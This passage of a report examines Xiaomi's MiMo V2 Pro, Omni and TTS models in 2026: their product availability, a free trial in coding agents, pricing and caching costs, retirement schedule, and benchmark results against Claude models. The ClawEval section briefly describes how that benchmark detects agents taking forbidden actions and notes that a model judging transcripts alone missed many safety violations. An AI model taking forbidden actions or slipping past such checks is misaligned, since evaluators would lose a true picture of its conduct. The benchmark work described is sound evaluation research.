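The test shows what Omni could do with the right software. An agent framework must have carried out its clicks, but Xiaomi did not identify the framework or the browser. It listed the test among Omni's capabilities and did not suggest that users of Xiaomi Browser could try it. The reports about Xiaomi Browser mention Pro and search. A person who opened the browser in March should have expected a written answer to a question about headphones, but no help buying them.

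Xiaomi later offered browser control in a product. In September it invited users to test MiMo Desktop, a computer program that can open web pages, collect information and fill in forms. The test used previews of a newer generation of models, and people had to apply for access.

### Which model went where

Gizmochina's claim holds for MiMo Studio if April is included, but the evidence for the other two products covers only Pro. Omni may have added indirectly to the confusion about Kingsoft. It was available in MiMo Claw, so people could use Kingsoft's preview to view documents it had made, but that wouldn't mean Omni was in WPS. TTS has no such connection, and none of the reports describes it reading web pages aloud in the browser or documents in WPS, although both would have been natural uses.

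Xiaomi also left TTS out of the free week in outside agent frameworks.

| Product | Pro | Omni | TTS | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Studio, chat | From 19 March | From 19 March | From 8 April | Dated log from Xiaomi |
| MiMo Claw | From 19 March | From 19 March | No evidence | Dated log from Xiaomi; models named by King of Computer Media |
| WPS Lingxi | In March | No evidence | No evidence | King of Computer Media and Sina |
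| Xiaomi Browser | In March | No evidence | No evidence | Saw and Sina |
| Five outside agent frameworks | Free for a week | Free for a week | Not in the free offer | Notice from Xiaomi |

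## How did developers use the models free in OpenCode and other coding tools?

For two weeks from 19 March 2026, developers could select Pro or Omni at no charge in a coding tool they already used. They did not need a Xiaomi account, because other companies' services passed on their requests.

### How a tool changes models

In the monthly sales report example, the coding tool kept the record of the job and the model only wrote the next step. A developer can therefore switch models halfway through. The tool sends the same record to the new model, which continues from there.

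To reach a model, a tool needs the address of a server, a key that identifies the customer and the name of the model. Xiaomi's *OpenCode Configuration*, a guide for customers of its paid API, has them enter all three in a short settings file. The file also gives the model's limits, which the tool uses to determine how long the record may become. The tool and server must also use the same format for requests. Xiaomi's API accepts the formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a tool that already works with either company's models needs little or no new code.

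Some toolmakers make it easier to switch models by offering a gateway, a service that connects to many companies' models through a single account. Developers can then choose another model from a menu.

The new model may still work less well than the old one. OpenCode's *Zen*, the documentation for OpenCode's gateway, warns that few models make good coding agents and that differences in how providers configure them affect quality. OpenCode therefore tests models before listing them and asks their developers how best to run them. Xiaomi's models, for example, return their reasoning separately from the call when they reason before calling a tool, and Xiaomi recommends sending all of that reasoning back with every later request. A coding tool that dropped the reasoning would still run, but probably with worse results.

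### What Xiaomi offered

Xiaomi named five partners in its notice: OpenClaw and the coding agents OpenCode, KiloCode, Cline and Blackbox. Pro and Omni were free only inside these tools, and anyone who called Xiaomi's API directly had to pay. TTS was not part of the arrangement, but developers could use it free on Xiaomi's own platform "for an extended period", with no end date.

| Tool | How to get free access | Free models |
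|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Choose a model with a "FREE" tag in the list for Zen, OpenCode's gateway | Pro and Omni |
| KiloCode | Choose a model with a "FREE" tag under Kilo Gateway | Pro and Omni |
| OpenClaw | Get a key from OpenRouter, enter it in OpenClaw and set the model's name | Pro and Omni |
| Cline | Select Cline as the provider, then the version of Pro with a "FREE" tag | Pro only |
| Blackbox | Wait: the tool was in final testing and "coming soon" | Not specified |

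It is unclear whether Blackbox users ever got free access. Xiaomi last updated the notice on 29 June, almost three months after the offer ended, and still listed Blackbox as "coming soon". Yet when Xiaomi extended the trial, it named Blackbox among the partners whose joint campaigns were popular with users.

Unlike the other routes, the OpenClaw route went through an outside service, OpenRouter. Users could change models by typing a command in the chat, running one in the terminal or editing a settings file. The model name they entered for Pro had no "free" label, and Xiaomi did not explain how OpenRouter would distinguish OpenClaw's requests from those of other programs.

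The partners gave Xiaomi access to a large audience. According to Xiaomi's notice, more than five million developers used OpenCode each month, and KiloCode had more than one million. The company did not say how many of them tried its models.

Kilo, the company behind KiloCode, promoted its free week with a contest to build the "worst captcha ever" using Pro or Omni. A captcha is a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. First prize was $500 in Kilo credits and $250 to spend at Amazon.

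### Choosing Pro in OpenCode

OpenCode runs in a terminal, as a desktop program or inside a code editor. In the terminal, going by Zen's documentation from June, the route was as follows:

1. The developer signs in to Zen, adds billing details and copies a key.
2. In OpenCode, the developer types `/connect`, selects OpenCode Zen and pastes the key.
3. The developer types `/models` and picks MiMo V2 Pro from the list.
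4. The developer describes a job in ordinary language. At each step of the job, OpenCode sends its request to Zen, which forwards it to the model's provider and returns the model's output.

Free models may not have required the first two steps. codesigils' *Free AI Models*, a third-party guide that lists Pro's free version, tells readers to start OpenCode, type `/models` and choose a model.

The free version of Pro was slightly more limited than the paid one. modelcompare.dev's catalog entry *MiMo V2 Pro Free* lists a maximum output of 64,000 tokens per reply, while Xiaomi's own API allowed 128,000. Few developers would have noticed, since an agent normally writes code in much smaller pieces. The catalog lists the full context window of about a million tokens, while codesigils lists "131K+". The catalog is probably right, because its figure matches Xiaomi's specification for Pro.

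Like the paid version, the free Pro accepted only text. The free Omni could also take images, according to modelcompare.dev. So a developer could have Pro rewrite a web page's code, switch to Omni to check a screenshot of the result, and then switch back.

Despite Xiaomi's restriction to five tools, developers may have been able to use the free models in others through Zen. OpenCode lets people use Zen with any other coding agent to avoid locking them in, though it may not have had this policy in March.

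### The second week

Xiaomi (2026) later extended the free period from one week to two, until noon Beijing time on 2 April. It cited the models' popularity, saying that Pro had stayed at the top of OpenRouter's daily, weekly and trending lists and that the campaigns with the partner tools were going well. The free offer probably helped Pro top those lists, because OpenClaw users accessed it through OpenRouter.

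Another free trial began six days later. From 8 to 22 April, developers could use Pro, Omni and the older V2-Flash in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, through a service called Nous Portal. The trial ended one day before Xiaomi released the V2.5 models.

OpenCode kept offering newer Xiaomi models free. By June its list included a free version of MiMo-V2.5 but not of Pro or Omni, and the September edition of OpenCode's *Zen* added a free V2.6-Flash. The March models, Pro and Omni, moved to OpenCode's paid Go subscription, and Docker's *OpenCode Go* lists both among the subscription's models.

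### Rate limits

Xiaomi's notice, Kilo's launch post and Zen's documentation don't give a rate limit for the free models, though there probably was one. According to Manifest's *OpenCode Zen 429* (2026), a help page from a company that sells a similar routing service, Zen passed on the provider's limit in August. Developers who used a free Zen model too heavily got an error, even if they had money in their accounts, and had to wait or switch to a paid model. The page covers Zen's free models in general and does not mention Pro or Omni.

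Xiaomi's documentation from May limits paying customers to 100 requests and 10 million tokens per minute. One agent working on ordinary files would stay far below both limits, but ten requests that each filled the million-token context window would use up a minute's tokens. These limits are very unlikely to have applied to Zen as a whole, since all its users would have had to share them.

### What happened to the prompts

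Developers who used Pro free in OpenCode probably had to accept that their data could be used to improve the model. OpenCode says that providers in Zen normally don't keep requests or train on them, but that most of the free models are exceptions. According to the June documentation, "collected data may be used to improve the model" during MiMo-V2.5's free period.

That edition no longer covers Pro, so Pro's terms in March are an inference, though a fairly safe one. The codesigils guide has the same warning for a group of free models that includes Pro. OpenCode also had such terms before the trial. In February, quino0627 published *opencode-disable-zen*, a plug-in that switches Zen off for people at work, because four of the free models then available could collect their data.

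As with Hunter Alpha, the data could include private code, but by the time of the trial users knew whose model it was. By June at the latest, Zen also let team administrators disable models that collect data.

OpenCode's wording does not specify which data the provider collects, how long it keeps them or whether a user can have them deleted. Xiaomi's notice and Kilo's launch post do not mention the use of prompts, so the terms in the other tools are less certain than those in OpenCode.

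It is also uncertain where the data went. OpenCode said in June that it hosted all its models in the United States. If that was already true in March, either Xiaomi was running Pro on American servers or it had allowed another company to do so, since it had not published Pro's weights.

### Who paid for the computing

Xiaomi probably bore most of the cost, but it did not say so in March. The best evidence is from late April, when Xiaomi announced the V2.5 weights. It offered the makers of agent frameworks "limited-time free support" so that their users could try MiMo models, and it named OpenCode, Hermes Agent and KiloCode as earlier partners. But Kilo wrote that "we're making them free", which could mean that it contributed. None of these statements shows whether Xiaomi and its partners paid each other.

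The free offer saved the most money for developers who gave the models long tasks, the kind Xiaomi had built Pro to handle. At Xiaomi's launch price of $1 per million input tokens, the 31,500 tokens in the sales-report example would have cost about three cents. A long job with 200 requests averaging 100,000 tokens each would have cost about $20, not counting output or any discount for cached text.

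### What developers reported

Independent reports from the trial are scarce and short. In *Ask HN*, an April thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude Code had tried OpenCode with Pro and found it "pretty good". They had also used Google's Gemini CLI, and a tool for Alibaba's Qwen models until its free access ended. For developers like this one, Pro was one of several cheap options, and the tools made it easy to switch to another.

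The codesigils guide recommends the free Pro for "fast inference" and calls it one of the fastest models available. It recommends other models, including Qwen3.6 Plus, for complex tasks. This is nearly the opposite of Xiaomi's description of Pro, but the guide includes no measurements.

Kilo wrote more about the models, but it was advertising them. It reported that Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha had quickly become top performers in its tool. It admitted that the earlier MiMo models sometimes lost track of the context in a large program, and called Pro and Omni a major leap forward. Kilo published this on the day the free week began, so its experience came from the anonymous test versions. It also claimed that the V2 models generate text 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast with multi-token prediction. That is not good evidence about Pro, because the figures closely resemble those Xiaomi had measured for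 V2-Flash, and Xiaomi had published none for Pro.

### MiMo Code, Xiaomi's own tool

In June 2026 Xiaomi released its own coding tool, MiMo Code, which it built from OpenCode's code. Xiaomi's *MiMo Code Released and Open-Sourced* acknowledges this, and the introductory file in the project's repository, Xiaomi's *MiMo Code*, describes the tool as "built as a fork of OpenCode". A fork is a copy of a program's source code that a different team develops separately. Xiaomi kept OpenCode's core functions, including its support for models from many companies.

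Most of what Xiaomi added helps the agent with long jobs. A second agent takes notes while the main one works. When the context window is almost full, the second agent writes a summary from which the main agent can continue. Every seven days, another agent goes through old conversations and notes, merges duplicates and compresses the rest for later use. If a user sets a goal, a separate model checks whether the agent has reached it before letting the agent stop, according to The Context's *Xiaomi MiMoCode*.

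Xiaomi ran the same MiMo model in MiMo Code and in Anthropic's Claude Code to test how much the tool affects results. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the model scored 62% in MiMo Code and 57% in Claude Code. On Terminal Bench 2, which tests work in a terminal, it scored 73% in MiMo Code and 68% in Claude Code. Five points is a substantial gain from changing only the tool. But Xiaomi ran the comparison itself and designed MiMo Code around its own models, so another company's model might not gain as much.

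MiMo Code launched with MiMo-V2.5 built in, not one of the March models. The model was free for a limited time and required no registration. Users could instead connect models such as DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, or import an existing Claude Code login. *MiMo Code Is the Open Source Answer to Claude Code* reports that the tool can also run with a model on the user's own computer. The Context describes the free access as a way to draw developers onto Xiaomi's platform and advises them not to plan their work around it.

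Xiaomi published the code under the MIT License, a permissive open-source license. According to the repository, use of the tool is also subject to restrictions in a separate document, and Xiaomi's hosted models have their own terms of service. Companies therefore have more terms to check than Xiaomi implied when it told them they could use the code without worrying about licensing constraints.

In the Hacker News thread *MiMo Code Is Now Released and Open-Source*, a user called pmdlt asked why Xiaomi had built a separate tool instead of contributing to OpenCode. Another user, mythz, replied that Xiaomi wanted to optimize the tool for its own models. This fits Xiaomi's explanation that models and frameworks work best when a team designs them together.

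MiMo Code's stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, rose from 101 on 10 June to 4,301 a day later, according to ghtrends' *MiMo Code* (2026). The ghtrends report also counted 310 open issues that month and cautioned that the early interest did not prove the tool reliable. Amplifying's *MiMo Code* later ranked the tool 39th of 40 command-line agents by the code changes they submit on GitHub, but Amplifying had no way to detect MiMo Code's contributions, so the low rank is not evidence that few people used it.

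## What did the models cost after the trial, and how long did they stay available?

Developers who kept using Pro after the free trial paid $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. They could use it for only two months, because on 1 June 2026 Xiaomi began sending all requests for Pro to a newer, cheaper model.

### Launch prices

Xiaomi set its prices on launch day. Pro cost twice as much per token for requests of more than 256,000 tokens. Omni had a single price because its context window ended at 256,000 tokens. Xiaomi made TTS free "for a limited time".

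Xiaomi listed the prices of two Anthropic Claude models on its product page for comparison. All prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Omni's cached price comes from the 22 May edition of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026).

| Model | New input | New input written to cache | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, up to 256,000 tokens | $1 | $1 | $0.20 | $3 |
| Pro, above 256,000 tokens | $2 | $2 | $0.40 | $6 |
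| Omni | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.08 | $2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $3.75 | $0.30 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $25 |

Xiaomi "temporarily" waived any charge for storing new input for reuse, and the waiver was still in place in November. Anthropic charges 25% extra for new input that it stores this way.

### Why cached input matters to agents

Because frameworks resend the whole record at every step, most of an agent's input is text that the provider has already processed. In the sales-report example, only 10,000 of the 31,500 tokens were new. With perfect caching, the developer would pay Pro's full price for those 10,000 and the cached price for the other 21,500, which would reduce the job's input cost from 3.2 cents to 1.4.

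Longer jobs benefit more. Suppose each request adds the same amount of text. The first request contains one unit, the second two, and so on, which makes n(n + 1)/2 units after n requests. Only n of those units are new, so the cached share is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

That is 60% for four requests, 80% for nine and 93% for 28. Xiaomi also measured an average of 93% with the V2.5 models, and heavy users reached 95% or more. At 93%, the input for a job of 200 requests averaging 100,000 tokens each would have cost about $5 with Pro, instead of $20.

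The discount applies only while the provider still has the text in its cache. When storage fills up, the provider deletes the text that has gone unused longest. A developer who returns to a job after several hours may have to pay full price for the entire record again.

### Was Pro one-fifth of Claude's price?

In its launch notice, Xiaomi compared Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and put its API pricing at "only one-fifth of theirs". A worked session can test this. Suppose a developer gives an agent two jobs. Each takes nine requests and ends with a record of 200,000 tokens, so no request reaches the higher price tier. Together the jobs use 0.4 million new input tokens, 1.6 million cached tokens and, say, 50,000 output tokens. The session costs:

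- Pro: 0.4 × $1 + 1.6 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $3 = $0.87
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.4 × $3.75 + 1.6 × $0.30 + 0.05 × $15 = $2.73
- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.4 × $6.25 + 1.6 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $25 = $4.55

Pro costs 19% as much as Opus, so the claim roughly holds for Opus, but it costs 32% as much as Sonnet. Pro's output price is one-fifth of Sonnet's, but its price is one-third of Sonnet's for new input and two-thirds for cached input.

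Xiaomi's price advantage was smallest on cached text, so more caching narrows the gap. If 93% of the same two million input tokens came from the cache, Pro would cost 22% as much as Opus and 36% as much as Sonnet. Very long requests narrow the gap further because Pro's prices double above 256,000 tokens. At the Claude prices on Xiaomi's page, the session would then cost 38% as much as with Opus and 64% as much as with Sonnet.

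These figures are based on every model using the same number of tokens for a job, which is rarely true. VentureBeat reported that Pro used 77 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, fewer than two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 (89 million) and GLM-5 (109 million). These counts don't show how Pro compared with Claude.

The same session would have cost about 39 cents with Omni. Xiaomi charged extra for web searches through its own service, at $5 per thousand outside China.

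### Subscriptions

Xiaomi began selling subscriptions called the Token Plan the day after the free trial ended, according to its *Feature Updates* (2026). Subscribers received monthly credits to use in coding and agent tools, including OpenCode, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Xiaomi charged one credit per token for Omni, two for Pro and four for Pro above 256,000 tokens. TTS used no credits. The plan had four tiers and a 12% discount on the first purchase.

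Xiaomi's announcement gave no lower rate for cached tokens. If they counted in full, the worked session used 4.1 million credits with Pro, and the tiers compare as follows:

| Monthly price outside China | Credits | Pro sessions covered | Cost per session if all credits are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 60 million | About 15 | $0.41 |
| $16 | 200 million | About 49 | $0.33 |
| $50 | 700 million | About 171 | $0.29 |
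| $100 | 1.6 billion | About 390 | $0.26 |

A regular user therefore paid less than half the $0.87 that the session cost at normal rates. Paying by the token was cheaper for anyone who ran fewer than seven such sessions a month.

Xiaomi estimated that the $6 tier would cover about 120 "medium to complex tasks". That allows 500,000 credits, or 250,000 Pro tokens, per task. This is only about eight times what the one-line fix to the sales report needed, so developers working on large programs would probably have completed far fewer than 120 tasks.

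On 23 April Xiaomi dropped the four-credit rate and added a 20% discount between midnight and 8 a.m. Beijing time, which is daytime or evening in much of the Americas. Xiaomi's chief financial officer, Lin Shiwei, said that subscribers accounted for 30% of the company's API usage by late May and that more than half of them were outside China (Caixin, *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek*, 2026).

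### Cheaper successors with open weights

The V2.5 models replaced Pro and Omni on the same day. V2.5-Pro cost the same as Pro, and the smaller V2.5 cost the same as Omni for requests of up to 256,000 tokens. Xiaomi said V2.5 did better than Pro in agent tests and cut API costs by about 50%. The prices support the cost claim, since the worked session cost 39 cents with V2.5, 55% less than with Pro.

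V2.5-Pro also had open weights, unlike Pro, which modelcompare.dev lists as proprietary. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi 1T MoE)* (2026), a guide from the hosting service Clore.ai, describes V2.5-Pro as the first Pro model with public weights. Luo had promised open weights at the March launch, but Xiaomi released them only with the next generation, under the MIT License.

Few developers could run V2.5-Pro themselves, because its weights take up about a terabyte and Xiaomi's example setup divides the model among 16 graphics processors. The weights mattered more because they let other companies host the model and compete with Xiaomi. According to OpenRouter's *Xiaomi: MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, different companies host the model, and OpenRouter can choose the fastest or the cheapest.

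On 27 May, Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of the V2.5 models by "up to 99%" and dropped the surcharge for long requests (*MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement*, 2026). Token Plan subscribers could now use five to eight times as many tokens for the same money.

The 99% price cut applied only to cached input in long requests to V2.5-Pro, which went from $0.40 to $0.0036 per million tokens. The price of new input in shorter requests fell by 57%, and the price of output by 71%. The cost of the example session fell by 74%, to about 22 cents.

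Xiaomi attributed the cut to its improved cache, which could now hold nearly five times as many tokens. The software also loaded the next layer's keys and values while the processor worked on the current layer, so reading from the cache added almost no time. This helps explain why cached input became so much cheaper than everything else.

But competition probably influenced the timing and level of Xiaomi's new prices. Caixin reported that Xiaomi had matched DeepSeek's rates, five days after DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. In April, Luo had warned AI companies against blind price wars before they had a sustainable business.

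### The end of the March models

Xiaomi retired each model in two steps. First it redirected requests for the old name to a newer model. Later it switched off the old name, and requests that still used it returned an error.

| Old model | Replacement | Requests redirected from | Old name ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 June | 30 June |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | MiMo-V2.5 | 1 June | 30 June |
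| MiMo-V2-TTS | MiMo-V2.5-TTS | 18 June, later changed to 27 June | 30 June |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 14 October | 21 October |
| MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 14 October | 21 October |

The two dates for TTS come from different editions of Xiaomi's retirement notice. *模型下线* (2026), from 12 June, gives 18 June, while *Model Deprecation*, last updated in October, gives 27 June. Xiaomi probably postponed the redirection, in which case TTS users had only three days before the old name was retired.

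Pro served requests under its own name for 75 days, and its users had 29 days between redirection and shutdown. V2.5-Pro lasted 174 days, but its users had only one week between redirection and shutdown.

### What redirection meant for developers

If a developer's settings file named `mimo-v2-pro`, the tool kept working on 1 June and still displayed the old name, but V2.5-Pro now produced the output. Xiaomi charged the new model's lower prices. On 30 June the tool stopped working until the developer changed the name in the file.

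Xiaomi promised that all of Pro's API settings would carry over, so existing requests would still be valid, but the new model might answer them differently. A company that had tailored its instructions to Pro could find that they worked less well, even though it had changed nothing. Xiaomi advised developers to check their bills for old model names and to test the replacement before the switch. The redirection could also mislead researchers, because anyone who tested `mimo-v2-pro` in June was measuring V2.5-Pro.

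Apps that used TTS's default voice switched to a voice called Bingtang (冰糖) in China or Mia elsewhere. Requests for the older V2-Flash also went to V2.5, which reasoned before answering by default. V2.5's default temperature, which controls how varied the output is, was 1.0 instead of 0.3, and its default output limit was half that of V2-Flash. Developers who had relied on V2-Flash's defaults could therefore get longer waits, less predictable answers or output that broke off early.

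The reseller BazaarLink withdrew Pro on 31 May, a month before Xiaomi retired the name, according to BazaarLink's *Mimo V2 Pro*.

Developers who depended on Pro could not keep using it after its retirement, because they could not download it or switch to another host. V2.5-Pro had open weights, so its users could do both in October, and they also had a choice of prices.

### Prices in late 2026

Xiaomi released V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash in September, again with open weights (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). Both models accept images, which ended the split between a text-only Pro and a separate Omni. They cost the same as the V2.5 generation, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026).

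In the November price list, Xiaomi charged the following per million tokens outside China:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Worked session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.22 |
| V2.6-Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed | $4.35 | $0.036 | $8.70 | $2.23 |

Xiaomi was still offering the V2.5 text-to-speech models free "for a limited time" eight months after it first used that phrase for text-to-speech. Pro and Flash cost half as much through the batch service, which suits work that doesn't need an immediate answer.

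UltraSpeed produces output up to 20 times as fast, according to IT之家's *小米 MiMo：Token Plan 的 Pro / Max 套餐限时支持 UltraSpeed 超高速推理模型* (2026), and costs ten times as much. From 19 November, the two most expensive Token Plan tiers included it for a limited time.

With tokens this cheap, other costs matter more. Fifty web searches cost 25 cents, more than the 22 cents of tokens in the worked session with V2.6-Pro. Caching also matters more, because a new input token cost five times as much as a cached one in March and about 120 times as much by November. A framework that changes text near the beginning of the record defeats the cache and can multiply the bill. Without any caching, the worked session would cost 91 cents, slightly more than the same session cost with Pro in March.

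Other hosts sometimes charge less than Xiaomi. On 4 December, ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight providers for V2.6-Flash. The cheapest, Featherless, charged less than half as much as Xiaomi for new input but more than four times as much for cached input. Featherless would be cheaper for the worked session, but Xiaomi would be slightly cheaper if 93% of the input came from the cache.

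## How well did the models perform, and what does their heavy use show?

In March 2026, Pro came close to the best models in agent tests, but it trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most of them, although Xiaomi said Pro had surpassed that model. Pro also became the most heavily used model on OpenRouter. Much of that use was free, and usage fell by about 60% around the end of the trial.

### PinchBench

PinchBench measures how well a model works inside OpenClaw. Its maker, Kilo Code, was one of Xiaomi's partners in the free trial. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks of the first version, which include creating a calendar entry, declining a meeting politely, sorting emails by urgency and writing a program that fetches weather data. Only a few involve code. Small programs check facts such as whether a file exists, and Claude Opus grades aspects such as writing quality.

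At launch, Xiaomi reported average scores of 81.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 81.2 for Omni, 81.0 for Pro, 79.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 67.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The differences at the top are too small to mean much. With 23 tasks, each task is worth at most 4.3 points, so the half point between Pro and Opus is about one-ninth of a task. The averages also moved by more than that within days. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a rival coding model, copied the leaderboard on 25 March, when Opus's average had risen to 82.3 and its best run had scored 87.4. By then, MiniMax M2.7 (81.8) and GPT-5.4 (81.6) were also above Pro's launch score. Xiaomi dated Pro's third place to 19 March, so Pro had probably lost it within a week.

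Kilo Code later listed the first version's faults in *PinchBench 2.0 is here*. The leaderboard ignored how many tasks a model had attempted, so a model with a perfect score on one easy task could outrank one that averaged 94.8% on all 23. At least one task was almost impossible. Grading sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without any warning. Nothing suggests that these faults helped Pro in particular, but they are another reason to give little weight to a difference of half a point. The second version has 148 tasks.

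### ClawEval

ClawEval is the stricter test. Researchers at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong created it and spell it Claw-Eval. A model passes a task only if it succeeds on all three attempts, so one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would pass about 73% of them.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, explain how they score an attempt:

score = safety × (a × completion + b × robustness), where a + b = 1

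Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished, and robustness measures how well it recovered when a tool failed. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, so good work cannot make up for breaking a rule. An attempt succeeds if it scores above 0.75. The researchers caused no tool failures in their main comparison, so every model got full marks for robustness.

The researchers also check what the agent did, not only what it reported. They keep a record of its actions, the logs of the services it used and a copy of the files it left behind. A language model judging the transcripts by itself missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their full system caught.

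Xiaomi calls PinchBench and ClawEval the standard benchmarks for OpenClaw. But Ye and colleagues ran every model in their own framework, which they modeled on tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. Their results therefore reflect each model's own ability more than how well it works with OpenClaw.

At launch, Pro scored 61.5 on Claw-Eval, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 66.3. These scores probably come from a version with 104 tasks. Claw-Eval (2026), the project's code page, lists 139 tasks after an update that added 35, and every score in Xiaomi's chart matches a whole number of tasks out of 104. On that version, Pro would have passed 64 tasks and each Claude model 69. Xiaomi described this result as "approaching Opus 4.6", which is fair for a gap of five tasks, but Pro was just as far behind Sonnet, the cheaper Claude model.

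Xiaomi ranked Pro third in the world on this test. Its chart left out GPT-5.4, which also had a score of 66.3 on the leaderboard by 25 March and would have put Pro fourth.

### Why other ClawEval scores circulate

Several different numbers for Pro appear under the name ClawEval:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 61.5 | Tasks passed in all three attempts, March version |
| 57.8 | Tasks passed in all three attempts, later version |
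| 76.4 | Tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, later version |
| 77.0 | Average score, later version |
| 81 | Pro's PinchBench score, which The Decoder reported as a ClawEval score |

The later version has 300 tasks. Pro was tested on the 199 that do not require images or video and passed 115. Sonnet passed 135 and Opus 140, so Pro's gap to Sonnet grew from about 5 percentage points to 10. Pro also trailed GPT-5.4 and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

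Pro was less consistent than Opus. It succeeded at least once but not every time on almost one task in five, compared with about one in eight for Opus. Developers using Pro would therefore have had to check its work more often, even on kinds of tasks it had done correctly before.

Pro did best on the 38 conversational tasks, in which a simulated user held back important information until the agent asked for it. It averaged 81.0, just behind Sonnet (81.9) and ahead of Opus (79.6).

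### Omni's results

Omni slightly outscored Pro on PinchBench but did worse on ClawEval, where it passed 57 of the 104 tasks (54.8%). On the later version of ClawEval, it passed 45.2% of the 199 tasks that Pro also took. Most of the difference came from the conversation tasks, where Omni passed 6 of 38 and Pro passed 23.

Omni also attempted the 101 tasks that involve images, documents or video, as did eight other models, and passed 16. It had the highest score in the category for building web pages, animating graphics and editing video, passing 9 of 27 tasks against 8 for GPT-5.4. Those tasks are similar to Xiaomi's TikTok demonstration. But Omni passed only 3 of the 52 tasks that required understanding a video, while the best models passed 8.

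Xiaomi wrote on its product page that, as an agent, Omni beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 "across multiple core metrics", but in its launch notice it put Omni's agent performance on par with Gemini 3 Pro's. The Decoder reported that Omni beat both rivals on MM-BrowserComp, a test of web research.

It is unclear whether Omni beats GPT-5.2 on ClawEval because sources report different scores for GPT-5.2. Omni scored higher than the 50.0 listed on Xiaomi's page for Pro but lower than the 59.6 in The Decoder's report on Omni.

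None of these tests measures generated speech, so they provide no evidence about TTS.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, used version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in March. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes this version as an average of ten benchmarks covering science questions, factual knowledge, programming, long documents and agent tasks. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the index is more independent than scores from a model's developer.

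Pro scored 49, according to Artificial Analysis's *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026). This was eight points above V2-Flash's 41 and one point below GLM-5, the leading Chinese model in that comparison. Omni scored 43.4, according to Artificial Analysis data copied on Design for Online's page about the model.

Xiaomi ranked Pro eighth on 18 March, The Decoder ranked it seventh, and Artificial Analysis ranked it tenth on 20 March. The models around it were only a point apart, so a new entry or a different way of counting versions of the same model could easily move it two or three places.

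The individual results are more informative than the rank. On GDPval-AA, which tests agents on tasks from real jobs, Pro had an Elo rating of 1426, the highest among the Chinese models compared. Sonnet 4.6 scored 1633 at its highest effort setting. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale, a 207-point gap means Pro's work would beat Sonnet's about 23% of the time.

Pro also made up fewer answers than its predecessor, V2-Flash. In a test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate was 30%, compared with 48% for V2-Flash. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when it does not know the right one. The improvement is useful for agents because guessing a file name or a setting can spoil a long job.

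Pro was cheap for its results. Artificial Analysis spent $348 to run the whole index with Pro and $2,486 with Opus 4.6.

### Did Pro surpass Claude Sonnet 4.6?

Xiaomi wrote in its launch notice that Pro had surpassed Sonnet 4.6 in "overall hands-on experience" and was approaching Opus 4.6. It also claimed on the product page that Pro was better than Sonnet 4.6 at coding. Yet in the launch notice, Xiaomi placed Pro's benchmark results in the same tier as those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the previous version of Sonnet.

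The published scores mostly favor Sonnet:

| Test | Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, average | 81.0 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| ClawEval, March version | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Claw-Eval, later version | 57.8 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 78 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| GDPval-AA, Elo rating | 1426 | 1633 | Not given |

MiMo-V2-Pro scored higher than Sonnet only on PinchBench, by less than half a task. On SWE-Bench Verified, the only coding benchmark in the table, it was 1.6 points behind, according to The Decoder.

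To support its claim, Xiaomi also cited its own engineers, who had tried Pro in depth and found the experience close to that of Opus 4.6. It also cited outside testers of an early version, who reported that it beat Sonnet 4.6 "in the majority of scenarios". Xiaomi did not say how many people took part, what tasks they used or whether the engineers knew which model they were judging. The outside testers may also have been more generous because the model was free.

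The evidence supports the claim that Pro was somewhat weaker than Sonnet 4.6 and much cheaper. Users could still have preferred Pro for reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as its speed or coding style. The comparison by Xiaomi's engineers is weak evidence of this, because they were judging their own product and the company published nothing that would let others repeat the comparison.

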